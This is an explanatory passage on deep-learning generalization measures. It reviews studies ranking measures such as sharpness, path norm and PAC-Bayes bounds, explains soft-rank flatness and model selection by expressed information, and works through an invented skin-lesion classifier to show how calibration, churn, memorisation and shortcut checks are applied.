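### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of measures, testing more than 40. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight penalty and optimiser, which is the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. The combinations gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped all runs at about the same training loss, because otherwise the training loss would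 have predicted the gap. Training accuracy was above 99%, so ranking the networks by gap is almost the same as ranking them by test error.

They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. This score can mislead, because a measure that reflected only depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36 on these networks. They also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which reduces the depth-only measure's score to 0.11.

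| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Inverse margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral measure | −0.54 | −0.43 |

The best measure orders about three in four pairs of networks correctly. That is slightly better than ranking the networks by their true gap after adding random noise of about 2 percentage points. The spectral measure is worse than guessing, because networks with higher values usually had smaller gaps. One reason is dropout, which reduces the gap but seems to make the weights grow.

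### Failures that averages hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, arguing that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest prediction. They took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two and a depth of three, and trained ten networks with each. They checked how often a measure predicted which networks would have the larger gap. In 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings.

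Most measures predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based ones grew with the data in small, shallow networks. Norm-based measures best predicted the effect of the learning rate. Many measures mispredicted the effect of depth in most cases. The effect of width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings had gaps that differed by more than the noise.

This is a strict standard, and someone who wants a rough prediction may accept a few failures. But the two studies' average results also differ. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance. Most networks in the first study used dropout and none in the second did, so how well a measure works may depend on details like this.

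Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, give more extreme examples. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. When they used SGD with momentum, a common optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. When they used Adam, another common optimiser, it was around 0.1 and followed no steady trend. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm again started at 100,000 or more, but test error barely changed.

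One cause is that many modern networks rescale the signals between layers, so multiplying all their weights by ten doesn't change their predictions. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, training with a growing learning rate can produce the same function at every step as ordinary training, while the weight vector grows by a constant factor per step. If that factor is 1.0001, the vector is about 22,000 times longer after 100,000 steps.

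The PAC-Bayes measure above depended less on the training settings, but it had nearly the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though test errors on them differ greatly. Zhang and Louis also criticise the tightest compression bounds because the compressed network makes many training errors, and its training error rises towards its test error with more data. The bound is still valid, but it mostly explains why the compressed network has a small gap rather than why the original network can fit its training data and still predict well.

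A measure should arguably respond to the optimiser, since different optimisers find different solutions. Zhang and Louis accept this when the predictions change, and object only when the measure changes a lot while the predictions stay the same. Their experiments with different optimisers don't fully establish that this happens, because two networks with equal test error can still disagree on hundreds of images. The rescaling argument does establish it, because rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged.

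They prefer a bound that, like the earlier guarantee for random search, is based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels. It ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty and rose with the share of wrong labels. But it doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it can't help to choose between two optimisers.

### A different measure of flatness

Sharpness did best in the first study, but the usual ways of calculating it from the curvature of the loss have a known flaw. Rescaling the layers of a network can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose the *soft rank* instead:

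soft rank = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ),

where the hᵢ are the curvatures of the loss along separate directions and λ is the strength of the weight penalty. It roughly counts the directions in which the curvature is larger than the penalty. With λ = 0.01 and curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.001, the soft rank is about 2.1. If the first curvature rises to 1,000, the sum of the curvatures rises from 11 to 1,001, but the soft rank hardly changes.

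Under some technical assumptions, they prove that a calibrated network's expected gap in the loss approaches the soft rank divided by n, the number of training examples, as n grows. A soft rank of 500 with 10,000 examples would mean a gap of about 0.05. In experiments with small networks on three image datasets, the soft rank had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the gap, compared with 0.28 for the sum of the curvatures and 0.08 for the largest one. These figures pool networks trained on different datasets and on 5,000 to 20,000 examples, so part of the correlation may reflect those differences, much as depth alone could produce a good score in the first study.

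The method is weakest for networks that fit every label. If a network isn't calibrated, its gap also depends on its squared error divided by its predicted uncertainty. As the network's confidence in every training label rises, this ratio falls towards zero on the training data but can grow without limit on new data, so the training set can't reveal this growth. Shoham and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate becomes less reliable as overfitting and overconfidence increase.

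### Choosing a model by expressed information

Choosing between models only requires ranking them. Nikolaou ranks them by expressed information, V, which measures how unpredictable a model's output is at a new input when the training sample is redrawn. If every candidate's most frequent prediction across these samples is the best one, a candidate with a lower V than another at every input can't have a higher excess error.

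The test on 15 real datasets mentioned earlier covered three kinds of label noise and five repeats, giving 225 cases. The six candidates were flexible methods set up to fit all their training labels, including a nearest-neighbour rule, a random forest and a network with 512 hidden units. *Regret* is the extra test error from not choosing the best candidate. Holdout validation trains on 80% of the data and tests on the rest, while cross-validation splits the data into parts, or folds, and tests on each in turn.

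| Method of choosing | Uses held-out labels | Average regret | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout validation | Yes | 1.36 points | 1.0 |
| Cross-validation, 2 folds | Yes | 0.98 points | 1.2 |
| Cross-validation, 5 folds | Yes | 0.56 points | 5.0 |
| Lowest V, from 2 separate halves | No | 0.55 points | 1.3 |
| Lowest V, from 5 overlapping folds | No | 1.01 points | 5.1 |

V computed from two halves of the training data had 60% lower regret than holdout validation and matched five-fold cross-validation, which is much slower. Held-out labels are few and noisy here, whereas V needs only unlabelled inputs. The halves must not overlap, because models trained on the same mislabelled example tend to agree on the wrong answer near it, which makes V too low. This happens in five-fold cross-validation, where each mislabelled example is in four of the five training sets.

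Candidates that are too rigid to fit the real pattern are the biggest problem, because they can be consistently wrong. With 19 candidates, including rigid and heavily regularised ones, choosing by V from two halves had a regret of 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation. Excluding every candidate that doesn't fit its training labels doesn't solve this, because it removed the best candidate in 85% of cases. The 60% figure is therefore an advantage within a group that often lacks the best available model.

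The other problem is asymmetric label noise, where annotators mistake class A for class B more often than the reverse. All candidates then learn a boundary shifted in the same direction, and their agreement hides the error. In these cases V had a regret of 1.21 points, compared with 1.00 for five-fold cross-validation and 2.18 for holdout validation. Nikolaou has not tested the method on large deep networks.

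### A table of failures

A model chosen in any of these ways can still have problems that a single ranking doesn't reveal, and each problem needs its own measure.

| Failure | Measure that detects it | What the measure needs | What the train-test gap shows | Blind spot of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from fitted noise | Test error minus that of a version that fits less | Held-out labels; earlier checkpoints or extra training runs | Usually an upper limit on the harm | Harm that all the versions share; harm from close fitting without noise looks the same |
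| Memorised individuals | Memorisation score of each training example | Many training runs with and without the example | The average score only | Near-duplicates, which lower each other's scores |
| Input-space instability | Adversarial error | Held-out labels and an attack | Nothing about nearby inputs | Errors that the attack misses, and changes larger than it allows |
| Churn | Share of predicted classes that differ after retraining | Retraining, preferably on a new sample; no labels | Nothing about which answers change | Mistakes that every training run repeats |
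| Forgetting | Forget fraction | Held-out labels and saved checkpoints | At most the net change between epochs | Can't separate lasting losses from random fluctuation |
| Poor calibration | Expected calibration error | Held-out labels and stated confidences | Roughly the calibration error, but only if the network is almost certain of every answer | Opposite errors in different groups of inputs |
| Compromised test set | Error on fresh examples, plus a search for duplicates | New labelled data, from another source if both sets may share a flaw | A value that may be too small | Can't separate a flawed old test set from harder new data |

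### One medical classifier

Suppose a hospital trains a network on 20,000 photographs to separate harmless moles from suspicious ones. It gets every training label right and 160 of 2,000 test images wrong, a test error of 8%. Because the training error is zero, the train-test gap is also 8 points and adds no information. The tests below are roughly in order of increasing effort, and their results are invented.

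The hospital can check calibration from the predictions it already has. If the network is nearly certain of every answer, its expected calibration error is about 8 points, and doctors shouldn't use its confidence to decide which cases to review. A few hundred more labelled images are enough to fit a temperature and correct the network's overall level of confidence.

Searching for duplicates also takes little effort, and in medicine the search should include different photographs of the same patient. Suppose 300 test images show patients who are also in the training set, and the network gets all 300 right. Its 160 errors are then all among the other 1,700 images. The error rate on those images is 9.4%, which is a better estimate of its error rate on new patients.

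If the hospital saved checkpoints, it can measure harm and forgetting without new training. Suppose the network had a test error of 7.2% at epoch 30, and has since forgotten 50 test images and learned 34 others. The forget fraction is then 2.5%, and test error has risen by 0.8 points. A difference of 16 images could easily be chance, particularly if someone picked epoch 30 because it looked best on these images. The hospital should repeat the comparison on other held-out images before it decides to stop training earlier.

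Attacking the test images takes more computing time but still no retraining. It would show how many correct diagnoses a tiny, deliberate change could reverse, which matters most if someone might tamper with the photographs. A high adversarial error wouldn't prove that wrong training labels caused it, and it would be a poor guide to how ordinary differences in lighting or cameras affect the diagnoses.

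Retraining once on a new bootstrap sample gives a first estimate of churn. If both networks have a test error of 8%, churn of 10% means that they share errors on only 3% of the images. Most of each network's mistakes depend on the training run, so averaging several networks would probably help. Churn of 1% means that they share errors on 7.5% of the images, and further retraining of the same kind is unlikely to remove those mistakes.

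The shared mistakes may come from ambiguous moles, wrong test labels or a pattern that the network can't learn. To find out which, several dermatologists could relabel a random sample of the test images. Relabelling only the 160 apparent mistakes would miss images where the network's prediction matched a wrong label.

Memorisation matters here because the photographs belong to patients. The random-label head of Becker and colleagues is a quick first test, and it can be a single layer trained on the finished network while all other weights stay fixed. Its results barely correlate with memorisation scores, so it can't replace them. The simple membership attack would be right only 54% of the time, but this overall accuracy doesn't measure the risk to the most exposed patients.

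Computing memorisation scores for all 20,000 images could take thousands of training runs, but the hospital could check 50 patients of particular concern with only 20. It would train each network on all the other patients plus a new random half of the 50. Each of the 50 would be in about ten training sets and missing from about ten, which is enough to spot scores close to 1.

New photographs from another hospital, with confirmed diagnoses, would probably cost the most and take the longest, so it makes sense to start collecting them early. If the network gets 20% of them wrong, the new cases may be harder, or the network may have relied on a shortcut, such as a ruler that the first hospital's doctors placed beside suspicious moles. Covering the rulers in the original test images, and an equal area in images without rulers, would help distinguish these explanations. If the error rises from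 8% to 18% only in the images with rulers, the network was probably using them, and the original 8% was too low an estimate of the error for any clinic that photographs moles without a ruler.
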